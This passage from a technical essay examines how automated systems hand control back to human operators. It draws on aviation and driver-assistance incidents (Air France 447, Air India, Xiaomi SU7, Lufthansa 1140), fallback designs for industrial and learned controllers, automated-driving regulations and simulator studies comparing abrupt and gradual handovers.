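On flight 447, the crew did not act on a continuous stall warning that was genuine. At Heathrow, the first warning apparently came from the fault, and nobody has yet published whether the second was genuine. A pilot who has lost air data can't easily tell the difference. Reacting to a false warning at 3,000 feet can use up height the aircraft needs, while ignoring a genuine one can be fatal at any height. The Heathrow crew had time to prepare in the holding pattern, so if the investigators confirm that the recovery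 was abrupt, time and checklists will not have been enough to prevent it.

The second event happened on 4 August, when an Air India A320 was flying from Phuket to Delhi at 36,000 feet with 145 people on board. The Tribune's *From triple hydraulic loss to PIC drug test* gives the sequence from the preliminary report by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. At 04:02:43 the flight control system detected a loss of pressure in one of the three hydraulic systems, which power the control surfaces. Four seconds later it detected the loss of the other two. One second after that, the autopilot disconnected and a continuous chime began. A two-second stall warning followed at 04:02:51.

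The aircraft rose 372 feet and then dropped to 292 feet below its assigned altitude. The seat-belt signs were off, and the movement threw people against the ceiling and overhead bins, injuring 24, four of them seriously. The Business Times' *Air India A320 issued stall warning when seatbelt signs were off* reports that the hydraulic systems began to recover about nine seconds after the first loss. The captain took over from the first officer during the event.

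When the first officer was handed control, the elevators and ailerons, which control pitch and roll, were unusable for about four seconds and the nose went up, according to an Airbus analysis described in Business Standard's *Air India A320 briefly lost key flight controls, Airbus analysis shows*. He pushed the stick fully forward and got "no direct response".

Hindustan Times' *At 36,000 feet, Air India flight to Delhi briefly lost all hydraulics* quotes a former airline pilot, Sharath Panicker, who thinks a second push, made once the system was responding again, caused the violent drop. This is one pilot's opinion, but it is plausible because a person who gets no response from a control tends to push harder, and the full movement takes effect when the control works again.

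The preliminary report, published on 4 September, did not explain the loss of pressure. Airbus asked the airline to check the pressure sensors and switches as well as the hydraulics. A confirmatory drug test on the captain was "non-negative", but the investigators have not linked the result to the event.

### The Xiaomi SU7 crash

Drivers can face an even shorter handover. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui, China. *Deadly crash casts shadow over Xiaomi's EV ambitions* (Caixin Global, 2025) reports that three university students died. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, Xiaomi's driver assistance system for expressways. *China's Xiaomi SU7 EV crash under investigation as company shares data* (TRT World) notes that the car was the standard version, which lacks lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance.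 Camera-based systems like this generally rely on learned image recognition, so this case is closer to learned controllers than the Airbus cases are.

Xiaomi published part of the car's log, which SHINE, a Shanghai news site, reproduced. The driver switched the system on at 22:27:17 and the car travelled at 116 km/h. The system gave a mild distraction alert a minute later, and at 22:36:48 it gave an alert to hold the wheel. At 22:44:24 it warned of an obstacle and began to slow the car. Roadworks had closed part of the road and diverted traffic into the opposite lane, according to Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet.

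The driver took over at 22:44:25. The log for that second shows the steering wheel turned 22 degrees to the left and the brake pedal at 31 per cent. The car hit the barrier between 22:44:26 and 22:44:28 at about 97 km/h, according to ChinaEVHome, a website about Chinese electric cars.

The time from the alert to the impact was therefore between two and four seconds. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* puts it at two, while TechNode's *Five key facts about a dramatic Xiaomi EV crash that kills three* (2025) gives no more than three. The difference matters because the car covered about 30 metres each second, if it slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h. Multiplying that by the number of seconds gives the distance to the barrier at the time of the alert. The table shows what would have happened with hard braking of 8 metres per second squared, a reasonable value for a dry road. It leaves out steering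 and any slowing before the hard braking starts. The last column uses the average response time of 2.3 seconds that TechNode attributes to the American road safety regulator.

| Alert to impact | Distance at the alert | Hard braking at once | Hard braking after 1 s | Hard braking after 2.3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | Hits at 34 km/h | Hits at 89 km/h | Hits at 116 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | Stops | Hits at 42 km/h | Hits at 102 km/h |
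| 4 s | 118 m | Stops | Stops | Hits at 65 km/h |

A driver with an average response time would have crashed in every case. This driver took over in about a second, and could have stopped only by braking hard and only if the interval was close to four seconds. The driver actually braked much less hard, possibly because they were steering at the same time or had not yet understood how close the barrier was. Slowing from 116 to 97 km/h in two to four seconds takes at most a third of the braking force assumed here.

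Automatic hard braking from the moment of the alert would have done better than any driver. That calculation favours automatic braking, because a car that brakes hard for every doubtful obstacle would cause other crashes, and the published log doesn't show how certain the system was. But the alert came so late that only an automatic response had a good chance of stopping the car. Asking the driver to take over meant waiting for the driver to respond, and there was too little time left for that.

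All of these times come from the manufacturer. Xiaomi gave its data to the police, and the city set up a special investigation team. Official findings about road accidents in China are usually not made public, as Hindustan Times' *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash* notes in covering a different accident. OECD's *Xiaomi Recalls Over 116,000 SU7 EVs* (2025) records that the company recalled more than 116,000 of the cars that September over a safety risk in the driver assistance. The recall doesn't establish what caused this crash.

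### When an abrupt handover works

The most important condition is that the process stays safe for a while if nobody touches it. Flight 447 would have roughly kept its pitch and altitude for at least the 49 seconds that the BEA simulated after the disconnection, though somebody had to stop the roll. The Xiaomi had two to four seconds, and the Air India aircraft was already pitching up when the pilot got the controls. Designers can estimate this hands-off time before deciding how to hand over control, and compare it with the time slow operators need. They can sometimes lengthen the hands-off time by freezing the last setting, as bumpless transfer does for the tank's valve.

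The controls also have to work and respond predictably. If they may be unresponsive for a few seconds, as on the Air India flight, the display should show this so that the operator doesn't keep pushing harder. It would be better still if the controls regained their effect gradually when power returned.

After an abrupt handover, the operator needs a safe action that doesn't depend on a diagnosis. Pilots can hold a known combination of pitch and thrust without working out which probe has frozen. The BEA says that such steps must be familiar enough to become reflexes, and that nothing on the displays should suggest a different action. A chemical reactor with several interacting valves may have no single setting that is safe in every state. Its operator must then diagnose the fault before acting, and the control-room cases suggest that this takes minutes.

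The alarm that announces the handover should also identify what has failed. On flight 447, the autopilot's alarm was far more noticeable than the change in the speed readings, so the pilots knew at once that they had to fly manually but not which information they could no longer trust. "Autopilot off, airspeed unreliable" would have been more useful. A computer can display this message only if it has identified the fault. The A330's computer had at least part of the information, because it had rejected the speed readings.

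A clean cut-off has to be complete, so steering bars that use the rejected data should go off with the autopilot and stay off until a person turns them back on. Whether to disconnect automatic trim is harder to decide, because removing it gives the pilot another job at the busiest moment, but keeping it can hold the aircraft in a stall. When two people share the controls, one must say who has them and the other must confirm it.

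If a learned controller runs a process close to a limit, the process may cross that limit before anyone could take manual control. A simpler automatic controller then has to hold the process until an operator is ready, even when the learned controller must be shut off immediately.

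## Graceful degradation

One form of graceful degradation is a simple controller that holds the process until an operator is ready. Engineers have four main ways to degrade a system in steps. First, they can replace a lost measurement so that the automation stays on. Second, they can drop the most advanced functions and keep the basic ones. Third, they can have the machine request a takeover and stop by itself if nobody responds. Fourth, they can have the operator and the automation share control, with the automation doing less and less.

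### A backup for lost airspeed

On older Airbus aircraft, the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust needed at least two independent airspeed sources that agreed. If ice blocked the probes, all three functions switched off together. Airbus had a partial solution, a backup display, before the loss of flight 447 in 2009. The company told FlightGlobal in 2006 that it had developed the display after cases in which the A330 and A340 could not isolate false speed data. The display replaced the speed figures with a red and green scale, and pilots had only to "fly the green". It used the angle of attack, so blocked pressure probes did not affect it, and Barthe (2007) presented it as a replacement for looking up pitch and thrust in a table. But it was optional on the A330 and worked only below 25,000 feet, while flight 447 was at 35,000. It also did not keep the autopilot on.

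The newer version gives a speed in knots at any altitude, and the autopilot can use it too. Airbus, in *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight*, explains that computers work it out mainly from the angle of attack, the load factor, and the aircraft's weight and configuration. The physics behind this is that the wing's lift has to equal the weight $W$ times the load factor $n$, which gives

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{2nW}{\rho_0 S C_L}}.$$

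Here $\rho_0$ is the density of air at sea level, $S$ is the wing area, and $C_L$ is the lift coefficient, a number that grows with the angle of attack. The result is close to the speed the pilots' display normally shows, and calculating it doesn't require measuring air pressure.

The calculated speed is less precise than a reading from a working probe. In a rough example, an airliner cruises at 270 knots with a lift coefficient of 0.5, which changes by 0.1 per degree of angle of attack. An error of half a degree in the angle then changes the lift coefficient by 10 per cent and the calculated speed by about 5 per cent, or 13 knots. Airbus gives the accuracy as ±15 knots and draws a line through the last digit on the display so that pilots don't read it as exact.

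With this extra source, the autopilot can step down instead of switching off.

| Air data that remain | Original design | Upgraded design |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources that agree | Autopilot on | Autopilot on |
| One air data unit | Autopilot off | On, without automatic landing |
| Only the calculated speed | Autopilot off | On, without automatic landing; pilots select the heading and altitude themselves |
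| None | Autopilot off | Holds level flight and heading only, with flaps and landing gear retracted |

Even in the last row, automatic thrust keeps the aircraft near the middle of its safe speed range. If flight 447 had carried this system and its angle-of-attack sensors had kept working, the autopilot would probably have stayed on and the crew would have had no reason to touch the stick. The computers can also check the remaining readings against the calculated speed, which partly addresses the BEA's warning about autopilots that fly on two false readings that agree.

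The A350 was the first Airbus whose autopilot could compensate for such failures. Airbus' 2023 article *Safety beyond standard* says the upgrades of the A320 and A330 began in 2020. Airbus' brochure *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) claims that the upgrades have cut autopilot losses after system failures by 70 per cent. By then, 52 per cent of the A320 family and 25 per cent of A330s had them.

The 70 per cent figure comes from the manufacturer, and the brochure doesn't give the number of failures it is based on. The figure also covers more than airspeed problems, because the upgrade keeps the autopilot on when the flight management system, the computer that stores the route, fails or restarts. Those events cause most reported losses of the autopilot. The figure doesn't measure accidents, which are too rare to show an effect. Airbus counts about one significant upset every two years in its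 whole fleet.

Airbus has also added a protection for when the autopilot does disconnect. In alternate law, the computers now limit how far a pilot can raise the nose, and the limit depends on altitude. This would have limited how far the prolonged pull on the stick raised flight 447's nose. In early 2026, a fifth of A320-family aircraft had this limit, and no A330s did.

### Lufthansa 1140

An autopilot that stays on also protects the aircraft when the pilot becomes incapacitated. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa A321 was flying from Frankfurt to Seville with 205 people on board. The captain left the cockpit at 10:31:30, and 36 seconds later the co-pilot had a seizure. According to *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024) by CIAIAC, Spain's air accident investigators, over the next 46 seconds he unintentionally switched off one of the seven flight control computers, changed the weather radar's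 mode and pressed the right rudder pedal with a force of 488 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kilograms.

The autopilot and automatic thrust stayed on. The pedal rolled the aircraft by 5 degrees and turned it by 2, and the autopilot corrected both. An air traffic controller called three times and got no answer. The captain returned to the locked door at 10:39, tried the normal entry procedure five times, and then used the emergency code. The co-pilot, who had partly recovered, opened the door before the code took effect. The aircraft had flown for about ten minutes with nobody supervising it. The captain diverted to Madrid and landed safely.

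If a fault had disconnected the autopilot during those minutes, control would have passed to the unconscious co-pilot. He nearly disconnected it himself by pushing on the pedal. The autopilot disengages when a pilot pushes the pedal more than 10 degrees from its trimmed position, which takes 450 to 500 newtons, and his push was within that range. Dieter Scholz, a professor of aircraft design in Hamburg, wrote on a copy of the report that the autopilot held "only with a lot of luck". CIAIAC found three other cases in which a pilot suddenly became incapacitated and moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected in two of them, but the other pilot was in the cockpit and took over.

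The force needed to disengage an autopilot is a compromise. If it is too low, a pilot slumped against the controls can accidentally switch the autopilot off, but if it is too high, a conscious pilot may end up pushing against the controls while the autopilot stays engaged, as the copilot did on the approach to Nagoya.

The autopilot could keep the aircraft flying for a while, but it could not choose an airport or land by itself. Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, compares the flight with that of a Learjet whose crew lost consciousness from lack of oxygen in October 1999. The Learjet also kept flying, but it ran out of fuel and all six people on board died. The site reports that in May 2026 the European aviation regulator said its preferred practice was to keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, though airlines don't have to follow it.

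### Dropping the optimiser first

When something fails, industrial plants have long dropped their highest-level functions first. In a refinery, an optimiser calculates the most profitable temperatures, pressures and levels every few minutes or hours. Ordinary control loops, like the proportional-integral controller on the tank, hold the plant at these targets from second to second. The optimiser only sends targets and doesn't move the valves, so the loops can run without it.

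Each loop is meant to receive a new target at regular intervals. If none arrives in time, the loop stops accepting remote targets, keeps the last one or switches to a preset safe one, and displays the change. The process is now less profitable but still under automatic control. If the loop also fails, perhaps because its gauge has broken, it holds its valve in place and switches it to manual control by the operator, while the other loops keep running.

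Suppose an optimiser has been holding the tank at 9.70 metres and fails while customers are drawing water. The control loop lowers the level to 8 metres, which takes about two and a half minutes at the fastest. If the loop later fails too and the valve jumps fully open, the operator has 250 seconds to start closing it, compared with 37 seconds after an abrupt handover at 9.70 metres.

The same exit path works for a learned controller in the optimiser's position. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described one that runs the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different settings would affect future energy use. The software discards settings that break the operators' limits, and the local control system checks the chosen ones again before applying them. Operators can leave AI control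 at any time, and the system then switches smoothly back to the site's conventional rules.

Google reported energy savings of about 30 per cent, and said it had given up some further savings by keeping the controller within a narrower range than it could have used. The narrower range also leaves more margin for whoever has to take over. In its announcement, Google gave no figures for how often the exit path was used or how well the cooling worked afterwards.

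Some learned controllers have no conventional controller to fall back on. In early 2022, the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a learned controller run a distillation column in a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves that experienced staff had previously set by hand because conventional control loops could not manage the job. When a controller like that stops, the work may go straight back to those staff, whose skills will have faded if the controller has run for years. An engineer who wants a fallback between the learned controller and manual control has to build one, even if it performs worse than the learned controller and only holds the column in a safe state.

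Government agencies now recommend fallbacks of this kind. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the US and six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, on AI in systems that control physical equipment. The agencies recommend failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They ask plant owners to set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a safety limit, and to include ways to bypass or replace the AI in their emergency procedures. They also advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

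The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't say when to choose traditional automation and when to choose manual control. The evidence on response times suggests using traditional automation first, wherever it exists and still has good data, and moving to manual control once the operator has had time to understand the situation. CISA also lists the loss of manual skills among the risks of relying on AI, which is another reason not to make manual control the only fallback.

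A controller can also give up performance and keep all its functions. Dehghani, Khan and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Human-on-the-loop Resilient Control of Inverter-Based Resources Under Actuator Degradation*, propose this for inverters, the electronics that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. They set a soft limit below the inverter's real maximum. When the controller calculates a command $u$ above the soft limit $u_s$, the inverter receives

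$$\frac{u + \mu u_s}{1 + \mu},$$

where the operator chooses $\mu$. Take a maximum of 100, a soft limit of 80 and a calculated command of 120. With $\mu$ at zero, the inverter runs at its maximum with nothing in reserve. With $\mu$ at 3 it receives a command of 90, and with $\mu$ at 9 a command of 84. The voltage strays further from its target, but some capacity remains for the next fault.

This could help with faults that automation hides. A very large $\mu$ makes the soft limit firm. In the tank whose leak grew for forty minutes while the level held steady, a firm limit of 80 per cent on the valve would make the level start to fall after twenty minutes. Five minutes later the level would be 15 centimetres low, and the operator would see the fault while a fifth of the valve's travel was still available to correct it. Dehghani and colleagues have tested the method only in simulation, and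 it requires the operator to estimate how much capacity the fault has taken, which may be slow in a real emergency.

### Warn, wait, then stop

A car can't leave its steering to a simpler control loop indefinitely, because the road keeps changing, but it can usually stop. Regulators have based their rules for automated driving on that ability. UN Regulation 157 has applied since January 2021 to cars that keep their lane and speed on motorways while the driver looks away. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 has allowed up to 130 km/h.

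When the car approaches a limit of its system or detects a failure, it issues a transition demand, a signal that the driver must take over. The signal must become more insistent within four seconds. Meanwhile the car keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver doesn't take over, the car waits at least ten seconds before beginning a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If the car can foresee a limit, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop in time even if nobody responds. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre at once.

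The car can give the driver ten seconds only if it can still drive itself. At 130 km/h, it covers 361 metres while it waits for the driver and another 163 metres while it brakes, so it must steer safely for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after the warning. At 60 km/h, the total distance is about 200 metres. The manufacturer therefore needs backup sensors, brakes and steering that still work after the failure. The Xiaomi SU7, whose driver assistance doesn't fall under this regulation, gave its driver two to four seconds.

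A fixed wait is much less dangerous if it ends in a stop. In the earlier example, where the median takeover time was 4 seconds, 6.3 per cent of drivers failed to take over within the ten-second budget. Under Regulation 157, their cars would brake instead of crashing. But one handover in sixteen would leave a stationary car on a motorway, so the manufacturer still has good reason to make the warning effective.

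On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted new rules for cars that do all the driving. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor cars in use and record safety data. The forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so they can apply to vehicles without driver controls. Nobody in such a vehicle can take over, so it has to reach a safe state by itself or with remote help.

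The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum held two votes. Under a 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules will accept cars approved in one another's territory. The United States, Canada and China belong only to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, and The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the same date. WAM reported that they would take effect in "roughly one month", but January fits the usual interval between a vote and entry into force under the 1958 agreement.

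China is writing its own mandatory standards in addition to these rules, for cars that may still need a driver to take over and for cars that don't need one within set conditions. According to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), the standards will also strengthen requirements for training and informing users. The UN framework doesn't cover assisted driving, which includes the Xiaomi car's system, although many more people use assisted driving than automated driving today.

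### Sharing the controls

A system can also hand over the steering gradually. In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both push on the same steering wheel, so the driver can feel what the automation is doing. The automation hands over control by pushing less and less. Engineers have tried this mostly in driving simulators.

Suppose a bend requires the wheel to be at 10 degrees, but the driver holds it straight for two seconds before steering correctly. After an abrupt handover, the wheel is 10 degrees short for those two seconds. If the automation's share of control instead falls steadily from 100% to zero over five seconds, the wheel has dropped to 6 degrees by the time the driver responds. The error in the car's direction grows with the average shortfall multiplied by its duration, which is 20 degree-seconds for the abrupt handover and 4 for the gradual one.

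That advantage reverses if the automation is wrong. If the automation holds the wheel straight in the same bend while an alert driver steers correctly from the start, an abrupt handover causes no error, but fading automation takes away 25 degree-seconds of steering, more than the inattentive driver lost before. Fading therefore suits a controller that is reaching a known limit and still steers well, but not a learned controller that has lost its safety filter and may be giving bad commands. A firm push by the driver should always end shared control at once.

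Automation can also share decisions with a person, rather than control of a steering wheel. In *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, Nylin, Lundberg and Johansson Westberg propose that automation approaching its limit should consult a person early and keep working, so that the person never has to take over in a rush. In their example, a highly automated air traffic system finds two aircraft on course to pass too close. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly right, but this would bring it too near the neighbouring controller's airspace. The automation can't ask that controller for permission, as a human could.

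The system therefore prompts the human controller for a decision while the turn would still work, at a time that suits their workload. It presents the decision as a trade-off between goals, because the controller already thinks about the traffic that way, and then carries out the choice. A left turn remains possible, though the aircraft would have to fly further. Nylin and colleagues illustrated the idea with one scripted scenario and an imaginary system, so they have shown how it would work but not that people would perform better with it. The approach also requires automation that can detect its limit well in advance.

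### Mode confusion

When automation is only partial, operators can be wrong about what the machine is still doing. On 6 July 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, were approaching San Francisco too high. One of them selected a mode that made the automation start to climb, then switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This left the automatic thrust on but no longer controlling the speed, while the pilots believed it would add power when needed. The aircraft slowed to more than 30 knots below its target speed and hit the sea wall in front of the runway, killing three of the 307 people on board. If the automatic thrust had switched off completely with a loud signal, the pilots might well have watched the speed.

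The more states a system can degrade into, the harder it is for the operator to recognise the current one. If five functions can fail independently, there are 32 possible combinations. If the system always drops them in the same order, there are six, but it sometimes has to give up a function that still works. Flight control designers accept some of this loss by grouping many failures into a few control laws, although pilots still have trouble with the differences between the laws.

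Partial upgrades add another source of confusion. A pilot who flies two A330s in one week may find that the same loss of air data disconnects the autopilot in one but not the other. Airbus acknowledges that airlines will have mixed fleets, and argues that the safety benefit outweighs the inconsistency. That is probably right, since the upgraded aircraft leaves its pilots with less to do, but the inconsistency makes the status display described earlier more important. The display should announce each step down as it happens and require the pilot to acknowledge any step that adds to their work, because a change in a small label is easy to miss.

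An operator who is still unsure needs one action that leads to a known state. On an aircraft, that may mean disconnecting the partial automation and flying by hand. In the tank, it would be a button that switches control to the basic loop at 8 metres, whatever the optimiser was doing.

### Backups that fail together

A fallback does not help if the fault that disables the main controller also disables the fallback. If the tank's level gauge sticks, the learned controller and the proportional-integral loop beneath it both hold the wrong level, so switching from one to the other does not correct the error.

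Adding more copies of a sensor doesn't help when the same fault affects all of them. In July 2018, a Malaysia Airlines A330 took off from Brisbane with covers on all three of its airspeed probes, so several readings were wrong in the same way. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau later recorded that Airbus had finished a modification in December 2022 to detect false airspeeds during take-off even when they agree with one another.

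Backup airspeed depends on the angle-of-attack sensors instead, and those can also freeze. In November 2014, as a Lufthansa A321 climbed out of Bilbao, two of its three sensors froze at about the same angle. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the correct one. Stall protection then pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later switched off one of the air data units, which made them safer because it put the aircraft in alternate law and removed the stall protection.

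As with the operator's instruments, the answer is to use different kinds of sensors. Airbus' *Airspeed information, whatever the conditions* (2025) describes using the engine as another source of airspeed, because debris affects an engine less than it affects a probe. Another defence is a mode that needs none of the doubtful data, such as the autopilot's basic mode, which holds level flight and heading without air data. The equivalent for the tank is a control loop that sets inflow equal to measured outflow. It can't correct the level, but it keeps working when the level gauge has stuck.

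None of this proves that the layers are independent, and engineers can test only for the causes of failure they think of. They should simulate the failure of each thing the layers share, such as a power supply, a network, or a cleaning crew that forgets the covers, and check which layers still work.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a safe fallback only in some situations. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, then stopped. Its software classified the collision as a side impact and began pulling over to the kerb, a standard response that engineers had designed to reduce risk. The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath, which made her injuries worse.

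Even a stop without a collision can leave a car in a fast lane or block an ambulance. Regulation 157 now permits cars with the right equipment to change lanes during the manoeuvre so they can reach the hard shoulder. Pulling over can't be a fixed rule either, as the Cruise case shows. After the crash, Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay where it was after a collision of that kind. The system needs several ways to stop and enough working sensors to choose among them.

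An aircraft has to find somewhere to land, and Garmin's Autoland can do this for some small aircraft and business jets. Once activated, it chooses an airport, alerts air traffic control, and lands and brakes by itself. Centrum.cz reports that it was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado. The operator later said that the pilots were wearing oxygen masks and had deliberately let the system continue. Large airliners can land automatically, but only after a crew has set up the approach. A system like Autoland could have landed Lufthansa 1140 if the captain had never got through the cockpit door.

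If the system can neither stop safely nor land, stepwise reduction can only delay the handover. Engineers then have to keep the system in a state that a person can manage, even if it performs worse, or follow Bainbridge's advice and not build it.

### Many cars and few remote operators

Fleet operators often place the human in a control centre instead of in the car. One person can then help many vehicles, as long as they don't all need help at once.

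On the same Saturday in December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. The robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop for drivers from every direction. Waymo said a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm their next move, and the power cut caused a surge of these requests. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. The company suspended its service and had cars pull over and return to their depots in groups.

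A calculation with invented figures shows how quickly this can happen. A fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote operators, and each request takes half a minute. Normally each car needs help once every two hours of driving, which keeps about four operators busy. Then the lights go out, and each car needs help every ten minutes. Keeping up would take about 48 operators. The ten on duty can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 50 minutes on average. It drives for ten of those minutes and spends nearly all the rest waiting. At any moment about 800 cars are standing still, although none has broken down.

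The cause is again shared, but here it affects demand for help instead of sensors. Staffing for an average day can't meet that demand, and staffing for the worst day would remove most of the saving from remote supervision. Waymo responded by sending the cars information about the power cut so that they could cross junctions more decisively. The company said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was smaller.

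That shortens the queue by removing a safeguard, the human check on those decisions. The tradeoff is reasonable if the cars have a good record of crossing dark junctions without help, but Waymo has published only the number of crossings. Fleet operators have other options that keep the check. One remote worker could handle requests from every car at the same junction, or the company could stop accepting new passengers when the queue passes a limit. A car that gets no answer within, say, 30 seconds should also have an alternative to waiting in the junction, such as turning into a side street while it still has room.

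## Direct comparisons of the two responses

Only a few experiments have compared abrupt and gradual handovers with the same drivers and hazards. Most used driving simulators, and in the gradual version the car usually kept helping to steer after the driver had taken over. Drivers generally steer more smoothly after a gradual handover, but there were too few crashes in the experiments to show whether it is safer.

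### Help with steering after the takeover

In *Highly Automated Driving*, a Delft master's thesis, van Dintel (2019) tested 30 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 100 km/h while the driver played Angry Birds on a touch screen. Every couple of minutes a stationary car appeared ahead, the system beeped, and the driver had to take over and change lanes. Each driver did this ten times with each type of handover and had 5 or 7 seconds before reaching the stationary car.

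In the abrupt version, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver steered or braked. In the gradual version, it kept pushing the wheel gently towards the centre of the lane. When the driver began to change lanes, it guided the car into the new lane over four seconds. This guidance did not fade out, and the automation shared the steering with the driver until the driver switched it off. The driver had to control the speed in both versions.

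Drivers responded about equally fast with and without the guidance. With it, their position in the lane varied less, they swerved less sharply, and they steered off the collision path earlier. But they also passed closer to the stationary car, probably because the guided lane change always took four seconds. If a driver responds 2 seconds into a 5-second budget, the car reaches the obstacle only 3 seconds into the lane change. These drivers wanted to turn more sharply, so they had to push against the wheel, and they pushed harder when they had less time. Guidance can therefore hinder drivers most in an emergency, unless it adapts to the urgency.

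There were four crashes in 300 abrupt handovers and one in 300 gradual ones. This difference could be due to chance, because if both methods were equally dangerous, five crashes would split at least this unevenly 37.5 per cent of the time. An experiment would need about 1,300 takeovers with each method to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size, and probably more, because one driver's takeovers tend to resemble each other. A timing error also gave drivers only 5 seconds instead of 7 in 45 of the abrupt handovers. When van Dintel compared the steering measures, he replaced each crash with the same driver's average from other takeovers, so the averages leave out the worst outcomes.

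Researchers in Japan have tried guidance that fades. Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018) developed a "shared authority" mode between automated and manual driving, because drivers who feel ready to take over may not be. Van Dintel describes a later experiment by Kondo, Wada and Sonoda (2019), in which the guidance weakened steadily once the driver began to steer. Drivers kept a steadier position in the lane than when the automation switched off as soon as they were asked to take over. However, they did not do significantly better than when the automation kept driving until they responded and then switched off completely.

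Part of the benefit of a gradual handover may come from keeping the vehicle under control until the person acts. An abrupt handover can also do this if the automation still works. Air France 447's autopilot disconnected when the speed readings failed, so it could not keep control until the pilots acted.

### Whether the car or the driver starts the handover

A driver may also take over without a request. In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) studied both cases with 16 drivers in a desktop simulator. In each trial, the car first drove itself for five minutes at up to 70 miles an hour while the driver searched for arrows on a laptop. Then either the car asked the driver to take over, or the driver took over unprompted after 280 searches. Drivers had no time limit, and the car continued to control its speed.

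The experiment compared four handovers. The immediate one gave the driver all of the steering. The delayed one kept a strong lane-keeping force on the wheel before releasing it. The third added a force that resisted steering into a vehicle in the blind spot. The fourth had the same blind-spot force, but its lane assistance was weaker and acted only when the car was about to leave the lane. The first phase lasted 2, 7 or 15 seconds, and then the driver had to change lanes, sometimes with a vehicle in the blind spot.

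With strong assistance, drivers mostly let the assisting force guide them when the car had requested the handover, but they put almost 50% more effort into steering when they had started it themselves. With weak or no assistance, who started the handover made no clear difference. Maggi and colleagues conclude that the car should keep strong authority only in handovers that it starts. This is sensible for safety as well as comfort, because a driver who takes the wheel unprompted may have seen something that the car has not detected.

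But strong guidance can mislead drivers. After delayed handovers started by the car, half of the 16 drivers wandered more in their lane once they were steering alone. Maggi and colleagues suggest that these drivers thought the car was still in control. In the questionnaires, drivers said that they had most of the control, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the four handovers. These results are some of the most direct evidence that a gradual handover can cause mode confusion, though only eight drivers wandered more.

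Crashes during the lane change were 50 per cent less frequent after a 15-second first phase than after a 2-second one, and 32.5 per cent less frequent than after a 7-second one. This supports giving people time at the wheel before a difficult manoeuvre, but it doesn't show that gradual handovers are safer, because drivers in the immediate handovers also waited 2, 7 or 15 seconds before changing lanes. Drivers on a real road could also have looked in the blind spot, but the simulator made it hard to see, so they had to rely on forces in the wheel, which only two of the handovers provided.

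### Failures and emergency braking

*Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, tested handovers after a simulated failure. The 32 drivers followed another car along a misty city street while the automation drove. In some events, the system shut down as if a sensor had failed, and a second later the car in front braked as hard as it could. In others, the car in front braked at the moment of the takeover request. The driver then had either full control or half of it, with a computer averaging the driver's steering and pedal commands with those recorded from an experienced driver.

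Shared control produced a statistically significant increase in the minimum time to collision in both types of event. This is the least time that remained before the cars would have hit each other if neither had changed speed. There was no significant difference in how long drivers were in danger or how severe the danger was. Drivers tended to brake later when they shared control, perhaps because they expected the car to help.

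In the urgent events, 26 drivers did clearly better with shared control than with full control, five did about the same, and one did clearly worse. Several drivers crashed while sharing control, but some of them may have crashed with full control as well, which would explain why only one did clearly worse. With shared control, that driver reacted 0.8 seconds sooner but braked ineffectively and reported a much higher workload.

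Averaging the driver's and the automation's commands can weaken emergency braking. If a driver at 50 km/h brakes at 8 metres per second squared and the automation doesn't brake at all, the car slows at only 4 and needs 24 metres to stop instead of 12. The automation in Zhou and colleagues' experiment was also unusually good, because the "failed" system could still draw on an expert's driving. After a real sensor failure, the automation might lack the position of the car in front. The result therefore applies best to failures that leave the remaining automation with good data.

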